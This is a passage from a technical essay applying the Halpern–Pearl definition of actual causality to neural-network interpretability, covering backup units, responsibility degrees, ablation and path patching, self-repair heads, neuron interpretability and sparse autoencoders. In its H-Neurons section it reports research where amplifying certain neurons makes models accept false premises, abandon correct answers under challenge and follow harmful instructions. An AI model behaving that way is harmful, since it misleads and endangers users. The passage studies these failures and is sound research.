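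In the sum model, a single variable *f* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ replaces the two neurons. It can be 0, 1 or 2, and it might stand for a feature or the output of one component, such as an attention head. The backup now switches on if *U* = 1 and *f* = 0, and the network fails if *f* + *B* ≥ 1. If we hold *B* at 0 and set *f* to 0, the network doesn't fail, so *f* = 2 is a cause by itself.

The layer model describes the network by the state of its residual stream after each of two layers. *R*₁ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the state after the first layer. The second layer adds the backup's output, so *R*₂ = *R*₁ + *B*, and the network fails if *R*₂ ≥ 1. *B* is not a variable in this model, so its work disappears into the equation for *R*₂. With the trigger present, that equation becomes

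*R*₂ = max(*R*₁, 1)

*R*₁ = 2 is not a cause of the failure. Setting *R*₁ to 0 or 1 gives *R*₂ = 1, and the network still fails. Freezing *R*₂ at its actual value of 2 guarantees the failure, and there is nothing else to freeze. *R*₂ = 2 is a cause, because setting *R*₂ to 0 prevents the failure directly. Since *R*₂ = 2 is a cause by itself, any set that contains both states fails minimality, so *R*₁ = 2 isn't part of a cause either.

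We can add *B* to the layer model as a variable, with the equations *B* = 1 if *U* = 1 and *R*₁ = 0, and *R*₂ = *R*₁ + *B*. Substituting the first into the second gives back the old equation for *R*₂, so the new model is a conservative extension of the old one. But we can now freeze *B* at 0 while setting *R*₁ to 0. This gives *R*₂ = 0 and no failure, so *R*₁ = 2 becomes a cause, and *R*₂ = 2 remains one.

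The whole-network model has no internal parts. Let *D* be 1 if the network has the disposition to fail on the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, with the context now also covering whatever training gave the network that disposition. Then

*F* = min(*D*, *U*)

Setting *D* to 0 prevents the failure, so *D* = 1 is a but-for cause of it. Whether a disposition is a legitimate variable is a separate question. No ablation of the neurons sets *D* to 0, because the network still fails on the trigger with both neurons silenced.

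The events *f* = 2 and *R*₁ = 2 are the same event, because both consist of the two neurons' outputs adding up to 2 at the same point in the computation. This event caused the failure in the sum model but not in the layer model.

This difference depends on whether the model includes the backup, not on whether it describes neurons or layers. If we delete *B* from the neuron model and move its effect into the equation for *F*, then *F* is 1 whenever the trigger is present, whatever the neurons do, and the pair of neurons is no longer a cause. So the neurons and the first layer are both causes when both models include the backup, and neither is a cause when both models omit it. The fault-tree theorem of Caltais and colleagues does not apply here, because the backup works by negation, switching on when the neurons are *not* active.

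The neuron model and the sum model, by contrast, are compatible. In an example that *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* takes from Halpern and Pearl, two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine adds up the votes. Although the total is a separate variable downstream of the votes, the two votes together are still the cause. If some part of the network likewise computes *f* from the neurons, one model can include *h*₁, *h*₂, *f* and *B*, with *f* = 2 as one cause and the pair of neurons as another.

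### Is the backup's silence a fair thing to hold fixed?

Whenever the neurons or their sum count as a cause, that result depends on a state in which the trigger is present but both the neurons and the backup are silent. The network never enters that state without intervention. A railway example from the same 2015 paper, originally due to Ned Hall, gives a reason to doubt such results. An engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have on the left track. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip did not cause the arrival. If "went on the left track" and "went on the right track" are separate variables, the flip did cause it, because the train never arrives if we hold "went on the left track" at "no" and undo the flip.

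Halpern handles the train example with a normality ordering. A train that fails to take the left track when the switch is set to the left is less normal than what happened, so the witness doesn't count. The same reasoning would rule out the witnesses for *R*₁ = 2, *f* = 2 and the pair of neurons, leaving only *R*₂ = 2 and *D* = 1 as causes.

However, once Billy's throw is taken as given, Suzy's rock obeys the same equations as the railway switch. Under the modified version, her throw is a cause only because of a state in which Billy throws with perfect aim and his rock doesn't hit. Most people still say that she broke the bottle. The equations alone don't settle whether the neurons are more like Suzy's rock or the switch. The rock seems the better comparison, because the neurons and the backup are separate units that can each produce the failure alone, whereas the switch only picks a route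 for a train that was coming anyway. A critic could answer that the trigger corresponds to the train, and that the neurons only pick the route by which it leads to the failure.

The witness is at least an experiment one can run. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, points out that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. *B* is a physical unit, so one can hold it at 0 while ablating the neurons. One can also cut the neurons' connections to the output but keep their connections to the backup. The backup then still receives two ones and stays off, and the failure disappears.

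Other variables correspond to no unit in the network. Let *S* be 1 if the second neuron is active and the first is not, and let the network fail if *h*₁ = 1, *S* = 1 or *B* = 1. This adds one variable to the neuron model without changing its behaviour. But freezing *S* at its actual value of 0 and setting *h*₁ to 0 now prevents the failure, so *h*₁ = 1 is a cause by itself, while *h*₂ = 1 is not even part of one. The same construction appears in the 2015 paper for the lightning and the match, with the defence that a modeller who adds only that variable evidently cares whether the lightning was responsible. In a trained network this defence is weak unless some later unit computes *S*, because otherwise the modeller alone has chosen which of two identical neurons is the cause.

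### The version, the background and the range of values

Under the 2005 version, a single neuron is a cause in the neuron model. To show this for *h*₁ = 1, let *W* contain *h*₂ and *B*, both set to 0. With *h*₁ at 0, the total is 0 and the network doesn't fail, which satisfies part (a). With *h*₁ at 1, the total is at least 1 no matter which other variables we change or restore, which satisfies part (b). AC3 then rules out the pair as a cause. As with the forest fire, the difference is mostly one of wording, since each neuron is already part of a cause under the modified version.

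In the layer model without *B*, making the trigger *U* endogenous instead of leaving it in the background creates a difference between the 2005 and modified versions that rewording can't remove. The 2005 version allows *U* to be set to 0, although it was actually 1. If *R*₁ is also set to 0, *R*₂ is 0 and the network doesn't fail. If *R*₁ is returned to 2, the network fails whether *U* is 0 or 1, so *R*₁ = 2 is a cause. The modified version allows *U* to be frozen only at 1, and the backup, hidden in the equation for *R*₂, then keeps the failure going when *R*₁ is set to 0. *R*₁ = 2 is still not a cause, nor part of one, because *U* = 1 is now a but-for cause by itself and any set containing both fails minimality.

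Halpern describes an election where the choice of background also matters. The Republican won by a landslide. Jack, a Republican, stayed home because his vote wasn't needed, and Jill, a Democrat, stayed home in disgust. In the simplest model, both abstentions are causes of the victory, since either person could have voted Democrat in a closer race. If the voters' preferences are exogenous, only Jill's abstention is a cause. Halpern calls making a variable exogenous a somewhat draconian solution and prefers to rank the possibilities by normality.

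The verdicts also depend on which values a variable is allowed to take. So far, each neuron could only be 0 or 1. If an experimenter can also set *h*₁ to −1, the second neuron is still at 1, so the backup stays off, the total is 0 and the network doesn't fail. That makes *h*₁ by itself a but-for cause under every version. In the 2015 paper's pollution example, one company dumps 100 kilograms into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2005 version, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100.

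The table keeps to the original values. "Layer model" means the version without *B* unless the row says otherwise.

| Causal model | Event | Modified version | 2005 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron model | *h*₁ = 1 (likewise *h*₂ = 1) | part of a cause | cause |
| Neuron model | *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 1 together | cause | not minimal |
| Sum model | *f* = 2 | cause | cause |
| Layer model | *R*₁ = 2 | not a cause | not a cause |
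| Layer model | *R*₂ = 2 | cause | cause |
| Layer model with *B* | *R*₁ = 2 | cause | cause |
| Layer model with *B* | *R*₂ = 2 | cause | cause |
| Layer model, trigger endogenous | *R*₁ = 2 | not a cause | cause |
| Whole-network model | *D* = 1 | cause | cause |

### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no definition of cause doesn't distinguish a sole cause from one of many. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has degree 1.

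Now give the example network *n* neurons that all copy the trigger, with a backup that switches on only when all of them are at 0. For the failure to depend on *h*₁, each of the other *n* − 1 neurons must go to 0, since any one of them is enough to produce the failure. The backup must stay at 0, but that is its actual value and so costs nothing. Each neuron therefore has degree

1/((*n* − 1) + 1) = 1/*n*

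Each neuron's degree of responsibility is 1/2 when there are two neurons and 1/100 when there are a hundred. If one variable stands for their sum, that variable has degree 1, because nothing else has to change. Degrees don't always add up to 1 as the neurons' do in this network. In the 11–0 election, they add up to 11/6.

These numbers also depend on which variables are treated as background. If the trigger is endogenous, setting *U* to 0 silences all the other neurons and the backup, and the failure then depends on *h*₁. Only one variable has changed, so the number for each of a hundred neurons rises from 1/100 to 1/2.

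Chockler and Halpern worked with the earliest version of the definition. For the modified version, *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) defines the degree of responsibility as 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the cause plus the number of frozen variables, minimised over all the causes that include the event and their witnesses. Frozen variables now count even though they keep their actual values. In the example network, the cause contains *n* neurons and the witness freezes *B*, so each neuron has degree 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/3 for two neurons. The sum *f* drops from 1 to 1/2. The same count gives high expenses degree 1 in the loan example of Strobel and colleagues, and gives negative cash flow degree 1/2 because it makes a difference only with unsecured exposure frozen. The modified count is more informative for somebody who wants to stop the failure, because *n* +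 1 is the number of units that have to be held at 0.

Grouping neurons into components changes the shares of responsibility again. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies teams of decision-makers and gives an agent who performs *m* of the actions in a cause a responsibility of *m*/*k*. If we treat a component containing both neurons as an agent, it gets 2/3, whereas the same two neurons merged into the single variable *f* get 1/2.

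Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to counting an agent's own frozen actions. In their example, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it a moment later had it still been clean. The first poisoning is a cause of the death only if the second action is frozen at "no poison", so the assassin's degree is 1/2. Without the fallback plan it would have been 1, so planning a second attempt halves the assassin's responsibility. They therefore leave the agent's own frozen actions out of *k*. In the network, the backup unit corresponds to the fallback plan. A component that contains the two neurons and the backup has degree 1. If the backup belongs to a different component, the component with the neurons has degree 2/3.

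## Neurons, attention heads and layers as variables

Researchers who look inside a transformer for the cause of a failure usually start with its neurons, attention heads and layers. These are easy variables to use because the architecture defines them and finding them takes no extra training, but it is harder to say whether they are good variables.

### What an intervention on each unit changes

A neuron in an MLP block adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Setting the activation to another value changes how much of that vector is added at one position in the text, and later components that read the stream may respond. The vector that an attention head writes can point in many directions. Replacing the head's output removes everything it moved from other positions, whether or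 not that bears on the failure. Replacing the residual stream after a layer overwrites the sum of everything the network has computed up to that point.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare such units by how fine they are, whether they are causal bottlenecks (all information must pass through them), and whether they belong to the network or come from something trained on top of it. Neurons, heads and layers all belong to the network, so only the first two of these comparisons separate them. They also differ in whether a person can say what the unit stands for. The table uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still study because they know its circuits well.

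| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Causal bottleneck? | Does it mean anything to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 36,864 | no | disputed |
| Attention head | 144 | no | sometimes, e.g. "copies a name to the output" |
| State after a layer | 12 | yes, taking all positions together | rarely, as a whole |

The residual stream after any layer is a bottleneck, because everything later in the network reads from it. If an experimenter overwrites the stream after a given layer, at every position, with its state from another prompt of the same length, the network produces exactly the other prompt's output. So as long as some such prompt would have led to a different answer, the state after that layer is a but-for cause of the answer the network gave. Because this holds for every layer and every failure, it cannot show where a failure arose.

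In the layer model of the example network, by contrast, *R*₁ = 2 was not a cause, because the backup there reads the trigger directly from the input. In a transformer, the backup could get the trigger only from the residual stream. If *R*₁ included the trigger as well as the sum of the neurons, replacing it with the state from a trigger-free prompt would also keep the backup off, and *R*₁ would be a but-for cause like any other layer's state.

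Layer experiments become informative when they overwrite the residual stream at only one position. But attention heads in later layers can copy the missing information from other positions, so the state at that one position is not a bottleneck, and the problem of redundancy returns.

### Two problems with changing one unit at a time

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted the but-for test without considering its known defects, two of which bias their results in predictable ways.

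One is redundancy. Suppose two neurons both raise the activation of a third unit, and either neuron alone is enough to nearly saturate it. Ablating one neuron then hardly lowers the unit's activation, so a search that tests neurons one at a time will discard both. The two neurons need not have the same function. Mueller imagines one that responds to geographical terms and one that responds to political terms, both feeding a unit that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions the two look interchangeable, and only more varied prompts would distinguish them.

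Mueller's remedy is to test in both directions, by ablating a unit where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. In the example network, injecting *h*₁ = 1 into a run without the trigger produces the failure, so this test detects the neuron that single ablation missed. It also detects the backup unit, since injecting *B* = 1 produces the failure too. Injection identifies units that could bring about the failure, including those that were inactive when it occurred, so an investigator still has to work out which of them caused it.

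The other defect concerns chains. *C* can depend on *B*, and *B* on *A*, without *C* depending on *A*. Mueller takes an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Without the boulder the hiker would not have ducked, and without ducking the hiker would have died, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Both versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition give the right result, that the boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival. Removing the boulder never leads to the hiker's death, whatever value one gives to the ducking, so there is no witness.

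Mueller quotes Halpern's sufficient condition for dependence to carry along a chain from *A* through *B* to *C*: *A* must be able to bring about every value *B* can take, and every causal path from *A* to *C* must run through *B*. The boulder example fails the second requirement because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. Most pairs of units in a transformer fail it too. Many paths connect a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 20, and no single head or neuron lies on all of them. Every path does pass through the whole state of the residual stream, but people find that the hardest unit to interpret.

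Mueller shows the practical problem on Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had extracted a circuit for this behaviour, keeping only units whose ablation changed the output. (The units were learned features, but the point also applies to neurons.) One unit in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, and nothing in the circuit fed into it. When Mueller reran the search with this unit's activation as the outcome, a chain appeared, from units that detect particular numbers, to units for sequences of numbers, to units for increasing sequences. These earlier units affected the layer-3 unit but had no measurable effect on the answer. But if a search keeps every such local dependence, the causal graph soon grows too big to read. Mueller would keep some of them and vary the prompts, so that those specific to a few inputs drop out.

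### Backup heads as preemption

GPT-2 small provides a close counterpart to the rocks that arrive one after the other. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the network continues with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, produce much of this behavior by copying "Mary" to the output. Earlier researchers had also identified eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. Researchers usually measure the margin, which is the score (or logit) the network gives to "Mary" minus the one it gives to "John".

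Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three name movers lowers the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Mueller classes it as preemption, with the name movers in the role of Suzy's rock and the backups in the role of Billy's.

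Mueller also writes that in such a case simple ablation would find the primary component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, as in the example network, ablating the primary components does not change the output, so the search misses both primary and backup components.

Gong and colleagues then ran a test very close to the modified Halpern–Pearl test. They ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the untouched run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. Ablating the name movers therefore lowers the margin by 0.28 when the backups can respond and by about 0.85 when they are frozen.

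Whether this makes the name movers a cause depends on the outcome in question. Suppose the averages described a single prompt. If the outcome is "Mary scores higher than John", the experiment supplies no witness, because a margin of 1.7 is still well above zero. If the outcome is "the margin is at least 2", the name movers pass, but only with the backups frozen, because the margin without freezing is 2.29. The variables and their equations are the same in both cases.

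Path patching is a standard technique that does this freezing systematically. The experimenter takes one head's output from a run on another prompt, inserts it into the original run, and holds the other heads at their original values, usually while letting the MLP blocks recompute. Any resulting change in the output therefore cannot have come through another head's response. In the terms of AC2, the inserted output is the alternative value *x*′ and the frozen heads are the set *W*, held at their actual values as the modified version requires.

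In path patching, the experimenter freezes whatever the chosen path dictates, whereas the definition requires only that *some* frozen set works, so a head that fails one path-patching test may still be a cause. Path patching also normally measures a change in the margin, which doesn't imply that the answer would have been different. Finally, it doesn't check minimality, which the definition requires.

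A researcher can freeze a backup only if they know it exists. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can be indistinguishable by activation, gradient and single ablation as long as the primary heads are in place. Someone who has examined each unit separately in the intact network may therefore have no way to notice that the causal model omits a backup, and in the example network that omission reversed the verdict on the neurons.

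Their method ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the primary heads are removed. Given one documented backup and one other head, it ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact network. Removing three other heads instead, which does similar damage, does not expose these backups. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking agreed in sign with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

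### Does the backup switch on?

The comparison with Billy's rock assumes that the backup was idle and then switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reject this assumption in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They point out that an ablation is a single measurement, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to what the ablation removed.

Ahmad and colleagues had four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For a neuron that carries the verdict, they set the activation to its original value (dose 1), the midpoint between the two statements (dose 0), the partner's value (dose −1), and steps between. At each dose, they measured how much each of a selected group of later units contributed to the verdict. The contribution changed almost linearly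 with dose for 68 of the 81 units, rather than staying flat and then jumping as a switch would. Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope, meaning that they contribute more to the verdict as the signal from upstream gets weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 at dose 1 and +3.9 at dose −1, so it was working against the answer in the untouched network.

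On this account, self-repair releases an opposition that was already present. The fitted lines predicted held-out doses reasonably well (*R*² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), though they bend beyond dose −1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to other units need not hold elsewhere. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' data fit this fairly well, since the backups' contribution rises gradually as more name movers are removed.

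The modified test runs the same way whether the later unit is a dormant backup or a counterweight, because one freezes the unit at its actual value in both cases. But the witness looks less reasonable for a counterweight. Billy's rock and Suzy's are separate processes, and one can imagine Billy's missing. A counterweight that keeps pushing at full strength after the thing it opposes has gone is a stranger state, since the network's weights connect the two. Somebody who uses a normality ordering to exclude far-fetched witnesses would therefore have a better case with a counterweight than with a dormant backup.

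The amount of repair also changes with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms (2025)* estimates a head's self-repair from the relation

change in margin ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

and finds that for one name mover in GPT-2's circuit the self-repair grows as fine-tuning on the task continues. An ablation that removes a behaviour at one stage of training might therefore do less later on, although the head's own direct effect is as large as before.

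### Has anyone found simultaneous overdetermination?

Preemption involves a backup that did not produce the outcome. In simultaneous overdetermination, as in the disjunctive forest fire, several causes were active and each was enough by itself. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet documented this in a large language model. Mueller's explanation was that the effects of components that promote the same output usually add up, so ablating any one of them makes a measurable difference.

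*Representation in large language models (2025)* nevertheless calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks. The disagreement is partly about which effect is meant. In an 11–0 election, every vote adds to the winner's lead, but no single vote decides who wins. Similarly, a neuron can add to the margin of an answer that would have been the same without it. Mueller is right that such a neuron is discoverable if one measures the margin, but single ablations will miss it if one measures only the answer.

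In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the middle term ("Simba") then outscored the correct answer ("Scar"). Overwriting twelve random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve selected neurons.

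For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset of neurons that changed the result had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. None of the twelve neurons was a but-for cause of "Scar" on its own, at least with the replacement values Yavuz used, though their effects on the margin were close to additive. Under the modified count, each neuron in one of the four-neuron sets has a degree of responsibility of 1/4.

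In many cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the result: 3 of 10 questions in the Qwen model, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Changing either subset is enough to lose the answer "Scar", so each is a but-for cause of that answer, like the lightning and the match when a fire needs both. "Scar" is therefore not overdetermined. "Simba" is overdetermined in a run where the experimenter has patched both subsets, because restoring one leaves the other patched. Yavuz identified these disjoint pairs from the margin and did not check them by generating text. They were more common where the model's original margin was small (13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, against 4 of 13 above), though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

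If either of two units is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating one does nothing and ablating both does a lot, so a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects is a sign of redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer (2026)* finds this in a language model with a purpose-built MLP block. Ablating a single unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information), because training had spread each feature over many units, but removing a larger block did more damage than removing its parts separately. *Wired for Overconfidence (2026)*, which looks for the components that make a language model overstate its confidence in its answers, finds the opposite. Ablating the ten most important components together did much more than ablating any one, but far less than the sum of the ten separate effects. This is expected if the components depend on each other,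 or if the effect has a floor.

The purpose-built network comes closest to what Mueller had in mind. For ordinary language models, these experiments establish redundancy, but they do not show two components that were each sufficient for an answer the model gave without intervention.

### Whether a neuron means anything

An intervention on a neuron is well defined whether or not the neuron represents a concept. But "neuron 2760 in layer 28 caused the false answer" explains little if nobody can say what the neuron does, and for years most researchers thought that individual neurons generally could not be interpreted.

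The older view is based on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A famous example in an image model fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, meaning that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still assume that each neuron's activation contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. On this view, neurons are the wrong variables, and finding better ones requires first training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder.

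In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputing the view that neurons usually mix unrelated jobs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons extending from one idea to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

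*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical companion paper, reports measurements on a different Qwen model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

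In Anthropic's November paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but its output is clear. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

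This suggests that the two sides are partly measuring different things. A neuron can fire for unrelated reasons on different occasions and still contribute a single concept each time. Actual causation concerns a particular occasion, so someone investigating one confident false answer needs to know what the neuron contributed on that run. The 1% figure is more relevant to that than a list of everything that ever makes the neuron fire.

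According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand (2026)*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture of a field that understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) makes a more specific objection, based on measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons they must keep falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

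Cammarata could accept those figures, since a neuron may be easy to describe however many others are active. But they are a serious problem for causal models. If a network uses 286,000 neurons to choose one token, a person could understand each of them and still have no way to search their combinations for a minimal cause. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

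### Neurons blamed for confident false answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to trace false answers to particular neurons. The researchers sampled answers to trivia questions from six language models, marked them true or false, and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer. They then fitted a classifier to predict falsehood from these contributions, with a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, called "H-Neurons" for hallucination, make up less than 0.1% of the total in every model. In Mistral-7B, the classifier judged 78.4% of trivia answers correctly, against 61.7% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. The method mostly transferred to questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, although in Llama-3.1-8B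 it did worse on these (43.1%) than random neurons did (50.6%).

To test causation as well as prediction, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how readily the models complied with dubious requests. Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Suppressing them tended to have the opposite effect, with some irregularities. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to over-comply, and that guessing is one form of it. The false-premise test, where a model might describe a cat's feathers, is the closest of the four to a test of confident false answers. The other three measure different failures.

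*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) weakened the claim to have found *the* neurons. It repeated the procedure with stricter labels on two 4-billion-parameter models and three sets of questions. False answers were again predictable, but of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that was not selected. Refitting on resampled data gave only partly overlapping selections, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The penalty that keeps the classifier small tends to select one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. In the example network, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, it could select either neuron and leave out the other, and nothing about the failure would justify the choice.

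Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, and on biomedical questions in the other model from 48.6% to 47.7%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2% and 50.4%. Cavus and colleagues take the drops, which are statistically significant, as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. The neurons do have an effect, but if they caused false answers, one would expect zeroing them to raise accuracy. The paper's scoring also counts an explicit refusal as incorrect, so it would give no credit for a switch from a false answer to "I don't know", which is the change one wants to detect when the failure is a confident false answer.

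Zero may also be the wrong replacement value. In another experiment, on Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz picked twelve neurons whose removal cut the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while removing random neurons did nothing. Yet giving the twelve neurons their values from *other* capital questions left the margin almost unchanged, because their activations hardly vary from one question to the next. They supply something like a constant that the network relies on, with no visible connection to any particular capital. The comparison with random neurons, which both H-Neuron studies use in some form, would not reveal this. Whether the twelve neurons count as causes therefore depends on which values are treated as serious possibilities. They are at least contributors to the margin if zero is allowed, but not if only values from similar questions are.

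The strongest neuron-level effects come from the true-or-false task of Ahmad and colleagues, who set neurons to the partner's value instead of zero. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron in layer 18 accounts for 52.7% of the total effect on the verdict, and in each of the other three models a pair of neurons accounts for slightly more than half. But the study kept only statements that the model had judged correctly, so the result concerns how a model gets a verdict right. Showing that these neurons caused a particular false answer would require starting from a prompt that produces it, setting the neurons to the values they take when the model declines to answer, freezing any later units that compensate, and checking whether the false answer goes away.

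## Learned features as variables

Neurons, heads and layers are parts of the network itself, but an investigator gets learned features by applying a separate method to the network's activations and interpreting each result as one concept, such as "encoded text" or "famous scientist". Researchers took up features because they believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts, a belief now in dispute. They mostly find features in one of two ways. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features without any prior hypothesis about their meaning, while an alignment search looks for a part of the activations that behaves like a variable someone has already proposed.

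### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave over

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that copies an activation vector by way of a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Let *x* be the residual stream at one position after one layer. In the standard form, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out, the first line computes the list and the second rebuilds the vector from it:

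*f*(*x*) = σ(*W*ᵉⁿᶜ*x* + *b*ᵉⁿᶜ)

*x̂* = *W*ᵈᵉᶜ*f*(*x*) + *b*ᵈᵉᶜ

Each number in *f* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*ᵈᵉᶜ is the direction that this feature adds to the copy. The function σ keeps the numbers from going negative and helps to keep most of them at zero. Training adjusts the matrices to make the following quantity small over a large body of text:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

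The first term measures the copying error, and *S* penalises having many features active at once. Some variants add a third term to revive features that never become active. The investigator chooses λ and the dictionary size, which is the number of features on the list.

The copy always leaves something over. Writing *d*ᵢ for the direction of feature *i* and *e* for the error *x* − *x̂*, we get

*x* = *b*ᵈᵉᶜ + *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *e*

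A causal model whose variables are features must include the *e* in this equation, or its predictions will differ from what the network does. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and four of them show how much *e* matters. In the table, a "loss recovered" of 1 means the network predicts text as well from the copy as from the original vector, and 0 means it predicts no better than with the vector set to zero.

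| Dictionary size | Features active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

A dictionary 128 times as large more than halves the error but doesn't remove it.

To ablate feature *i*, an experimenter can subtract *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ from *x* and let the later layers run. This keeps the error *e* and the other features at that position at their actual values, which the modified version permits. But if the error is always held fixed, it is never tested as a cause. A thorough search would also set *e* to zero, or to its value on a prompt the model answers correctly, and check whether the failure goes away. If it does, *e* is a but-for cause, although nobody can say what it represents.

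### Dictionary size and the list of causes

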